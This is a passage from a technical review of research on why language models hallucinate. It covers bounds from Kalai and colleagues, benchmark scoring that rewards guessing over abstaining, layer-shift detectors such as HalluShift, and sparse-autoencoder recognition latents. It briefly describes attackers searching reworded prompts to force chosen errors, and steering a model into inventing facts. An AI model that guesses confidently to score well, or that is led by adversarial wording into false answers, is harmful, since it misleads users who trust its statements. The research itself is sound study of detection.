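An AUROC below 0.5 for perplexity means the model was usually more confident on the unfamiliar dataset than on the familiar one. The distances did much better, except on legal texts. Those shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set, and the model translated them well, so the distance was arguably right to rate them as familiar despite their label.

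These AUROCs measure how well the scores tell datasets apart, which is easier than telling good outputs from bad ones. Ren and colleagues also had people rate summaries from 1 to 5 and computed each score's rank correlation with those ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all the datasets together, the correlation was 0.385 for the relative distance of the output and 0.300 for perplexity. Among BBC articles alone, it was only 0.053 for the distance and 0.256 for perplexity. So the distance predicts fairly well which kinds of text will cause trouble, but it barely helps identify bad answers to familiar inputs. Those errors should be rare if input shift fully explained hallucination.

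### Why a well-trained model still makes errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that also covers such errors. They argue that a model will make things up even if its training data contain no false statements. They published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI.

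Their method is to show that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then they set the model a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution, and so are valid, and half are random errors. The model passes a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any model,

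err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error when it generates text.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that it misjudges in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is usually tiny.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

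The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the model wrongly rejects valid texts, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model puts as much total probability on texts at or below this threshold as the training distribution does. Very little of that probability can fall on valid texts, because there are few of them, so the rest must fall on errors.

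Suppose a person's birthday is not in a model's training data, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Each probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

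If "I don't know" counts as a second valid text, a model that always writes it never makes an error, although it still rejects the true date in the test. The bound allows this because δ rises to 1 when the model puts all its probability on a sentence that, in this example, the training distribution never produces. A model can therefore avoid errors by being badly calibrated.

Pretraining tends to reduce δ because it minimises the average negative log-probability of the training text, and if δ is not zero, the model can lower that average by rescaling the probabilities above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect δ to be small after pretraining, but not necessarily after the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

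### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are the extreme case of facts that follow no pattern. For such facts, the bound depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. If a dataset mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, even though two of the three birthdays appear only once.

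The idea comes from Alan Turing's estimate of "missing mass", the probability that the next example will be something new. If many things have turned up only once so far (singletons), there are probably many more that have not turned up at all, and a calibrated model has to guess when it gets a question about one of these. The singletons only indicate how much is missing. The model could have memorised them, so it need not be wrong about them.

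With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That is an approximation for very large datasets. With a million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million, it guarantees 18%.

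The prediction fits the pattern in which models rarely get capital cities wrong but often invent birthdays. It fits made-up references less well. The title of a paper usually appears in many places, yet invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues concede that the singleton rate, which is low for titles, doesn't explain these errors, and they suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles.

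This "poor model" explanation is sound in principle. Early language models predicted each word from only the two before it, so they could not reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", however much text they were trained on. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model must be wrong at least half the time if the two cases are equally common, but they have no comparable proof for references. If researchers attribute false answers about rare facts to missing data and false answers about common facts to a poor model, almost any result fits the theory. To test it properly, someone would have to predict from a model's design which common facts it will get wrong.

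### How grading rewards guessing

Base models may have to guess, but developers could teach them to abstain in later training. Kalai and colleagues think this has not fully worked because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave a little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

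Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain.

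To see how scoring affects the appeal of a fix, they had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores when the question did not mention the scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the fix | Score with a 1-point penalty, without and with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 |
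| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 |

The fix lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when errors were penalized. Stating the penalty helped even without the fix, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models did not adjust enough. Without the fix, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points and would have done better by never answering.

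Kalai and colleagues also report that the fix wins under a stated rule with no penalty, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they used a different fix in that condition. With that fix, the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a developer from adopting this kind of fix, but not that the scores caused the guessing. Showing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

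### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The original bound, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), applies only to calibrated models that never abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the later work, argues that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain, although people often quote the 2023 title as if it applied to all language models. For example, a database that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know" never hallucinates. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by relaxing the other condition. They deliberately made models less calibrated by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well.

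Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucinations. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, true statements are rare and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If one unseen statement in a thousand is true and a model puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements, then on average 9.99% of its output will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Under the same assumptions, the 2023 bound had an error term that grew with the size of the training set, so it remained possible that enough data would remove the problem. Das and Srivastava's bound has no such term, so a model that innovates will hallucinate however much data it has seen.

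The result depends mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for algebra. A model that has learned to solve equations can give the right value of p in 24 = 2p even if it has never seen that equation, and its answer is far more likely to be true than a random number. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework is simplified. It has no prompts, and it counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it. The result is best read as a limit on how accurately a model can state arbitrary facts, and we can infer little from it about reasoning.

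### Reworded questions

The hardest case for this view is a question that the model usually answers correctly until someone rewords it, as in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. Missing facts can't explain the error. The bound doesn't explain it either, because it is an average over prompts and assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that errors may be more common when it fails. They list distribution shift as a separate cause and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

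A defender of this view could say that rewording a question is an input shift. Liang and colleagues' naturalness scores count against this, but they are based on perplexity, which Ren and colleagues found to be a poor guide to shift, at least when computed on a model's outputs. A better test would compute the relative Mahalanobis distance of each question before and after rewording and check whether the increase predicts failure. Without an independent measure, the explanation is circular, since any prompt that causes an error can be called unfamiliar afterwards. Random-token prompts are unfamiliar by any measure, but the view predicts only that they will cause some error, whereas the attacker can choose which error.

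The translation experiments suggest a better answer. Raunak and colleagues found that adding a word to a sentence was most likely to make a model hallucinate if it had memorised that sentence. A language model may likewise have learned some answers together with a particular wording of the question. A correct answer would then show only that the model could continue one familiar sentence. If so, rewording the question should cause the most errors on facts that the training data state in only one or two ways, and far fewer on facts stated in hundreds of ways. Researchers could check this with an open model whose training data are public.

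Because the search looks for the worst wording among many, it can also turn ordinary variation between wordings into a high failure rate. How often unselected wordings cause errors has to be measured separately.

The view also implies that a model's hidden states should look the same during a lucky guess as during an unlucky one. Someone who guesses birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries, and knows no more on that occasion than on the others. A detector that could reliably tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, on questions the model had no way of knowing the answer to, would be strong evidence against the view.

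## The view that hallucinations show up as shifts between a model's layers

A model might process tokens differently when it hallucinates, even if the question is familiar and the answer sounds confident. Dasgupta and colleagues introduced a detector called HalluShift in 2025 to try to measure this difference. They suspect that a response often gets a small detail wrong and then drifts further from the facts while staying coherent. If the layers behave unusually during that drift, HalluShift should be able to detect it from a single response, without repeating the question or looking anything up.

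HalluShift measures shifts between a model's layers without comparing anything to the training data, so a question that appeared thousands of times in training could produce a larger shift than a bizarre one. Other metrics, such as the Mahalanobis distance that Ren and colleagues used, measure how unfamiliar an input is.

HalluShift detects many false answers, but it is much less clear that its success depends on the change between layers, because simpler detectors that use the hidden states directly seem to do at least as well.

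### How HalluShift works

While the model writes its answer, HalluShift records the hidden state and the attention output of each new token at regular intervals through the layers. It turns each of these vectors into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

softmax(h)_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j)

HalluShift then compares the result at layer l with the result at layer l + r, where r is the window, using the Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. HalluShift averages each measure over all the tokens in the answer, so the number of features doesn't depend on the answer's length.

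*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) applies the method to six other models with a window of 2. In a 32-layer model, it compares the hidden states at layers 2 and 4, then 4 and 6, and so on up to 32, which makes 15 pairs. Attention at the odd-numbered layers provides another 15. With two measures per pair, 60 numbers represent the whole answer.

HalluShift adds some features that have nothing to do with layers. At each step t, let p_t be the probability of the most likely next token and q_t that of the least likely one. Three of the features are:

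- the minimum token probability, min p_t, which is the model's confidence at its least certain step
- the maximum spread, max (p_t − q_t), which is the largest gap at any step between the most and least likely tokens
- the mean gradient, the average of |p_{t+1} − p_t|, which measures how much confidence jumps around from one step to the next

If p_t is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 over three steps, the minimum is 0.4 and the mean gradient is (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45. The spread is almost equal to the highest value of p_t, here 0.9, because the least likely token in a vocabulary of 32,000 can't have a probability above 1/32,000.

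A small two-layer neural network takes all these features and produces a hallucination score. Dasgupta and colleagues trained it on 75% of the labelled answers in each dataset. The labels came from BLEURT, an automatic score of how similar an answer is to a reference answer, so the quality of the labels depends on that score.

### What the distance between two layers means

Suppose a hidden state has only three entries, and softmax turns it into (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at layer 10 and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) at layer 12. The Wasserstein distance between these is either 0.4 or 0.2, depending on what the entries represent.

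If the numbers are amounts of mass at positions 1, 2 and 3, then 0.3 has to leave position 1. Of this, 0.2 moves one step and 0.1 moves two steps, so the distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. If they are three sampled values in no particular order, the calculation first sorts them, then compares 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their average is 0.2.

The description by Alansari and colleagues fits both versions. A programmer can easily choose one by accident, because passing only the two vectors to the one-dimensional Wasserstein function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns 0.2. To get 0.4, the programmer has to pass the positions as values and the vectors as weights.

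The positional distance depends on the order of the entries, which is arbitrary in a hidden state. Swapping the last two entries in both vectors raises the distance from 0.4 to 0.5, even though renumbering the entries consistently throughout a model would leave its answers unchanged. The sorted distance avoids this problem but does not depend on which entry is largest, so it is zero between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Cosine similarity reflects that change, falling to 0.33, compared with 0.86 for the original pair. This may be one reason to use cosine similarity alongside the sorted distance.

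The softmax step is also odd because it acts on the raw entries of a hidden state, which are not scores for anything in particular, whereas softmax at the end of a model produces word probabilities. It also greatly exaggerates the largest entries. If one of 4,096 entries exceeds all the others by 10, and the others are equal, it receives 84% of the total probability. The distance may therefore mostly reflect a few extreme entries. A classifier can still find useful patterns in such distances, but they are hard to interpret as how far the model's "thinking" has moved.

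### How well it detects false answers

The main comparison is with HaloScope, a 2024 detector that looks for patterns in the hidden states of unlabelled answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In TyDiQA-GP, the model answers from a supplied passage. The AUROCs in the table come from *HALLUSHIFT++* (Nath, Basu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor to HalluShift by four of HalluShift's five developers.

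| Model | Dataset | HaloScope | HalluShift | HALLUSHIFT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.786 | 0.899 | 0.908 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | TyDiQA-GP | 0.940 | 0.876 | 0.897 |
| OPT-6.7B | TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.899 | 0.927 |
| OPT-6.7B | TyDiQA-GP | 0.810 | 0.851 | 0.876 |

HalluShift beats HaloScope in three of the four cases, but it has a large advantage because it learns from hundreds of labelled answers, while HaloScope learns from unlabelled ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of looking at layer shifts from the benefit of having labels. HaloScope clearly wins the fourth case, TyDiQA-GP with LLaMA-2-7B, despite its disadvantage.

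Dasgupta and colleagues also tested parts of their detector separately on LLaMA-2-7B and TruthfulQA. Layer shift alone reached an AUROC of 0.815. Adding cosine similarity raised this to 0.846, and then adding the token probabilities raised it to 0.899. The larger of these two gains came from the token probabilities, which don't involve a comparison between layers. The order of addition affects the gains, because a feature adds less if it overlaps with earlier ones. Still, layer shift alone did far better than guessing, so the layer measurements contain some information about which answers BLEURT will mark as false.

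Detection worked best with a window of two layers. This makes sense, since neighbouring layers tend to have very similar hidden states and a wide window can smooth over brief changes. But the result doesn't show that anything special happens over two layers when a model hallucinates.

### Other models and labels

The re-run by Alansari and colleagues gave less impressive results. They used 772 TruthfulQA questions and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was factually correct, counting "I don't know" as not hallucinated. Their classifier had three layers instead of two, and they also trained a separate version on each group of features. The table shows the AUROCs on the English questions.

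| Model | Hidden states | Attention | Token probabilities | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.710 | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.699 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.635 | 0.700 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.647 | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.673 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.649 | 0.619 | 0.702 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.654 | 0.695 | 0.546 | 0.698 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.725 | 0.829 |

Only Aya comes near the 0.899 reported for LLaMA-2-7B. Alansari and colleagues changed both the models and the labels, so their results can't show which change lowered the scores. With 193 answers in the test set, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07, so most of the differences within a row could be due to chance.

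Across the six models, changes in hidden states and changes in attention both average about 0.69, token probabilities average about 0.64, and the full set of features averages 0.72. This modestly supports the layer hypothesis, because the layer features seem to add some information beyond the model's confidence in its next token. The advantage is far from universal, and for Ministral, token probabilities alone do better than either kind of layer feature.

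The same study plotted the Wasserstein distance from layer to layer for some example answers. The curves differed a lot between models. ALLaM's peaked in the middle, Ministral's rose gradually towards the later layers, and Qwen2.5's and SILMA's spiked early. Within each model, however, false and correct answers had much the same curve. Alansari and colleagues concluded that the distance mainly reflects a model's architecture. Cosine similarity separated false from correct answers more consistently, particularly in the upper layers of several models.

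The Wasserstein features can still be useful. Each classifier handles only one model, so a shape shared by all of that model's answers doesn't prevent small deviations from being predictive. The plots cover only a few examples, but they count against the idea that the shifts between a model's layers look visibly different when it hallucinates. Any difference in the distances is small compared with the shape that all of the model's answers share.

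### The successor and its image tests

HALLUSHIFT++ adds 12 features to the 62 that Nath and colleagues count in the original. Two of them compare a single early layer with a single late one, on the theory that the two differ more when a model hallucinates. Others measure how strongly attention concentrates on a few places, whether confidence falls over the course of the answer, and how often the text repeats itself. Two of the 12 are redundant because each is 1 minus another feature.

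The gains over HalluShift on text questions ranged from 0.009 to 0.028. A quarter of TruthfulQA is only about 204 answers, so the smallest gains could easily be noise.

The gains were much larger on descriptions of images. Nath and colleagues tested eight models that accept images, using two image datasets. The original HalluShift had AUROCs of 0.515 to 0.711, close to guessing in most cases, while HALLUSHIFT++ had AUROCs of 0.828 to 0.965. The researchers attribute the improvement to the new internal features, which they designed for problems such as attention scattered across irrelevant parts of an image.

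HALLUSHIFT++'s own analysis suggests that features of the text explain its results more simply than shifts between layers do. The method also splits each description into chunks, such as an object or an adjective with its noun, and judges each one separately. In a test of how to split the text, the AUROC was 0.612 with no splitting and 0.847 with the full method. For the best-performing model, the most important feature was a chunk's position in the description, with an importance score of 0.214, followed by the number of chunks, at 0.031. Anyone could compute both from the text, without access to the model.

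A chunk's position is a plausible clue, given the drift into general remarks that *Mirage in the Eyes* described. If false details tend to come late, a detector can do well by flagging the end of every description. To show how much the internal features add, Nath and colleagues would need to compare HALLUSHIFT++ with a detector that uses only the position and number of chunks.

The weak results for the original HalluShift matter more for the hypothesis. If hallucination had a general signature in the change between layers, it should also have appeared when these models described images. One possible explanation is that HalluShift averages over the whole description, which can hide one false detail among a dozen true ones. In that case the hypothesis could still be true, but the method would work mainly on short answers.

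### Other measures of internal change

Several other detectors look for changes inside the model, but they compare different things.

HIDE, the single-layer detector by Chatterjee and colleagues, rests on the hypothesis that the prompt and the answer become statistically decoupled when a model hallucinates. The formula for its dependence measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is:

HSIC(X, Y) = ‖C_XY‖², where C_XY = E[φ(X) ⊗ ψ(Y)] − E[φ(X)] ⊗ E[ψ(Y)]

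φ and ψ turn each hidden state into a longer list of features, and ⊗ multiplies every feature in one list by every feature in the other. If X and Y are single numbers and φ and ψ leave them unchanged, C_XY is their covariance. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If Y always equals X, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and HSIC is 0.0625. If Y is independent of X, both are 0.

The extra features are meant to catch relationships that covariance misses. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², then Y depends entirely on X, but their covariance is 0. If φ includes X² as a feature, the covariance between that feature and Y is 2/9, which reveals the dependence.

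HIDE needs no training and only one response. Chatterjee and colleagues tested it on six open models and four datasets, two that supplied a passage and two that relied on the model's memory. On average, its AUROC was about 29% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best rival that also uses a single response. A gain of that size would raise a score of 0.60 to about 0.77. HIDE also scored about 3% higher than the best method that samples several responses, and took about half as long. All the rivals in this comparison were training-free, so it doesn't show how HIDE would perform against HalluShift.

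Decoupling fits the translation errors that Agarwal and colleagues studied, in which the output had nothing to do with the source. It fits invented birthdays less well, because a model that makes up a date for a particular person is still responding to the question, and the wrong date may depend on the person's name as much as the right one would. Yet HIDE also worked on questions that the models answered from memory. Perhaps a model uses more of the prompt when it has learned the answer than when it is guessing, but a low HSIC score isn't enough to confirm this.

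HIDE's performance also barely depended on which layer it used. This suggests that a useful signal can be found at many layers without measuring the shifts between them.

Translation research has examined individual layers more closely. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) studied 3,414 translations from a German-English model with six decoder layers, numbered 0 to 5. One of its measures is the Wasserstein distance between the model's attention to the source sentence and a uniform distribution, meaning attention spread evenly across the sentence. A large distance means attention is concentrated in a few places.

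For translations with no support in the source, this distance had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 2 and stayed above 0.93 from layers 1 to 4, but it reached only 0.584 at layer 0. The best AUROC at any layer was 0.672 for translations that were largely but not entirely unsupported, and 0.667 for repetitive output. At layer 5, these fell to 0.461 and 0.374. Both are below 0.5, so using the distance to pick the hallucination from a pair of translations would be wrong more often than right. Layer 5 concentrates its attention strongly whether or not the translation is good.

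These results support a limited version of the layer view, since this measure depends heavily on the choice of layer. They also show that "hallucination" covers several kinds of error with different internal signs. A detector that is excellent at catching output completely detached from the source may be mediocre at catching subtler errors, which are closer to the ones that current models make.

Another approach, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026), applies the model's output step to the hidden state at every layer to get a provisional prediction of the next token. It then checks whether each layer moves the prediction in the same direction as the layer before. For example, if only two tokens are possible and their probabilities go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) and then to (0.4, 0.6), the changes are (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.3, 0.3). These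 point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1. The method marks a layer as a "hallucinated layer" if this similarity falls below a negative threshold.

Comparing the layers' provisional word predictions is easier to interpret than measuring a distance between raw hidden states, because the probabilities refer to actual words. However, the method would also flag a layer that corrects a mistake, such as when the early layers rank a common misconception highest and a later one ranks the truth highest. The provisional predictions may also be unreliable, since training optimises the output step only for the final layer.

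Two further methods have similar-sounding names but make different comparisons. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wasserstein distances between the hidden representations of several responses to the same prompt. One of its scores measures how far apart the responses are, and another measures how complex the pattern of differences is. The method tests consistency, so a model that repeats the same false answer could pass. HalluZig (Samaga and colleagues, 2026) is one of a group of detectors that treat attention as a changing graph. It uses zigzag persistence, a technique from topology, to track which structures, such as loops, appear and disappear as the graph changes.

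### Whether the change between layers matters

A detector based on layer shift could succeed simply because hidden states contain information about errors. Subtracting one state from another would then preserve some of that information without adding any. Testing this requires comparing a detector that uses the differences between layers with one that uses the hidden states themselves.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses a detector called DRIFT to compare layers in this way. DRIFT takes the hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the model and averages each layer's states over the answer's tokens. For each of the six possible pairs of layers, it records the difference between the two averaged vectors, the length of that difference and the vectors' cosine similarity. A logistic regression trained on these features then predicts hallucination.

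Their control, DRIFT-concat, uses three of the same layers but concatenates their hidden states instead of subtracting them. They also tested SAPLMA, a 2023 detector that uses only the last token's hidden state at a single layer. The table shows average AUROCs over 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

| Detector | What it uses | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Differences between layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
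| DRIFT-concat | Hidden states at three layers | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA | One hidden state at one layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |

On TruthfulQA, DRIFT-concat did better than DRIFT for all 12 models. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains, it did better for eight, worse for three and the same for one. The way researchers build such benchmarks can distort the absolute scores, but all three detectors used the same data.

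There is a simple mathematical reason why subtraction would not help. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. If it gives the difference between layers a and b a set of weights w, the contribution is

w · (h_b − h_a) = w · h_b − w · h_a

A detector with access to both hidden states can do the same by giving h_b the weights w and h_a the weights −w. It can also use information the two layers share, which subtraction removes. For example, states of (5, 1) and (5, 3) have the same difference as (0, 1) and (0, 3). If the first entry distinguishes false answers, the difference won't reveal it. Differences could still help if they made the useful pattern easier to learn from limited data, but the results for the 12 models give little sign of that.

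PARALLAX also lists an AUROC of 0.43 on TruthfulQA for "HalluShift", but Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced the method with a single cosine distance between two layers and no trained classifier, so the low score is not strong evidence against HalluShift itself. It does rule out the crude hypothesis that a hallucinating model just changes its representations more than usual between those two layers. The actual HalluShift can learn that a large change matters at some layers and a small change at others.

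Despite its confusingly similar title, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) offers another explanation of what detectors pick up. Its shift is the difference between the average hidden state of correct answers and that of hallucinated answers at the same layer. If correct answers average (1, 2) and hallucinated ones average (1.5, 1), the mean shift is δ = (0.5, −1). A detector then only has to measure how far a new hidden state lies in that direction.

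Removing δ from the hidden states reduced detection to chance in all nine conditions tested, which included Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The difference in averages therefore seems to be nearly the whole signal for the study's paired correct and hallucinated answers. According to the study, something about the pairs themselves could be responsible, and ruling this out would require tests on freely written answers. The direction also varied greatly between datasets, which is a problem for building a general detector.

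The study predicts that methods which discard the raw hidden states will do worse than a well-regularised logistic regression on those states. HalluShift discards them, reducing thousands of numbers per layer to a distance and a similarity. It may still have an advantage when labels are scarce. With about 60 features and about 600 training answers, its classifier is less prone to overfitting than one with the 49,164 features that DRIFT uses for Llama-3.3-70B. Training both kinds of classifier on the same labelled answers, with increasing amounts of data, would show whether this advantage is real.

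## The view that hallucinations come from a failed check on what the model knows

Detectors that read hidden states may work because those states encode whether the model recognises the person or thing in the question. A model asked when LeBron James was born has a date to retrieve, but a model asked the same about "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, can only guess or decline. On this view, an internal recognition signal influences whether it guesses or declines. The model hallucinates when the signal wrongly indicates recognition, or when it correctly indicates a lack of recognition but has too little effect on the answer.

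This view is compatible with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that a model without the relevant fact has to guess, but it adds a check that can prevent the guess. There is good evidence that small models carry a signal of what they know. It is much less clear that they normally rely on the particular signals researchers have found.

### Finding the recognition directions

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for the signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

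x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d_j is a fixed direction, and a_j is its activation, which is zero for most directions. Researchers call each direction with its activation a latent. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt state and the number of active latents. Suppose b is zero and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state (3, 4) can be written as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty favours the second version because it uses only one latent. Researchers hope that latents found this way correspond to recognisable concepts.

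Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about them, such as a film's director. If a model got at least two attributes right, the entity counted as known. If it got all of them wrong, the entity counted as unknown, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for unknown entities is

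s = f_unknown − f_known

where each f is the share of entities in that group on which the latent fires. A latent that fires on 45 of 50 unknown players and 2 of 50 known ones scores 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86. For known entities, the subtraction runs the other way.

To find a general signal, they ranked latents by their worst score across the four types. A latent that scores 0.86, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 is ranked by its 0.60. One that scores 0.95 on three types but 0.20 on cities ranks lower, because it misses most of the difference between known and unknown cities. The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "unknown" latent fired on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men".

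On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" latent fired on 53% of titles and the "known" latent on 6%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the "unknown" latent still missed almost half of the songs.

Rare names also contain improbable tokens, so the latents might only measure how predictable the text is. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the latents' activations and token probability in ordinary web text. But the latents fire on only about 0.5% of tokens in that text, so the overall correlation could be tiny even if those tokens were clearly harder to predict than average.

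### Steering between refusal and invention

The next experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden state at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

x_new = x + αd

They chose α, the size of the push, to be between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the normal hidden state.

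Adding the "unknown" direction produced almost 100% refusal for all four types of entity. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength, because steering that strongly might cause refusals whatever the direction.

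They also removed the "unknown" direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state. If that direction is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Refusals fell sharply. I find this more persuasive than the steering result because it doesn't depend on a very large steering coefficient. But it removes the direction at every layer and every token, so it also disrupts anything else the model uses that direction for.

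The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" direction did not reduce refusals. The Gemma autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their directions changed refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have repurposed a signal that the base model already had.

Steering is not selective, since the "unknown" direction also made Gemma decline to answer about a famous basketball player. It also doesn't always stop the model from making things up. When Ferrando and colleagues asked where Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. It declined to answer at steering strengths of 200 to 400, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, although all the players in the dataset played basketball. From 700 upwards, the text started to break down.

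### How recognition could affect recall

When a model completes a fact about a known player, early attention heads (units within an attention layer) combine the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads attend to that token and copy the player's attributes to the position where the answer begins. For Kawhi Leonard, one such head in Gemma 2 2B promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads pay less attention to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction lowered attention to known names, and adding the "known" direction raised it for unknown ones.

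In Gemma 2 2B, the top "unknown" latent reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random latents. In the 9B model, the top latent beat only one of ten, although the second-ranked one beat nine. The mechanism may be real in both models, but choosing the latent by its separation score doesn't reliably find it.

Suppressing these heads explains why the model retrieves no attributes, but not why it refuses to answer, because a model that has retrieved nothing could still output a guess. Some other mechanism has to turn the failed lookup into "I don't know".

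### Refusal as the default

Researchers at Anthropic proposed such a step in 2025, after studying Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity into features, which are similar to latents, and traced which features raised or lowered others on a given prompt. In their account, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model is conversing with a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for familiar people or topics suppress it.

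Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the default adds 2 to the "can't answer" features, an unfamiliar name adds 1, and recognition subtracts 3. A question about the unknown Michael Batkin gives a total of 3, and the model declines. A question about Michael Jordan gives −1, and it answers. If Batkin's name wrongly triggers recognition, the refusal disappears and the model answers even though it doesn't know who he is.

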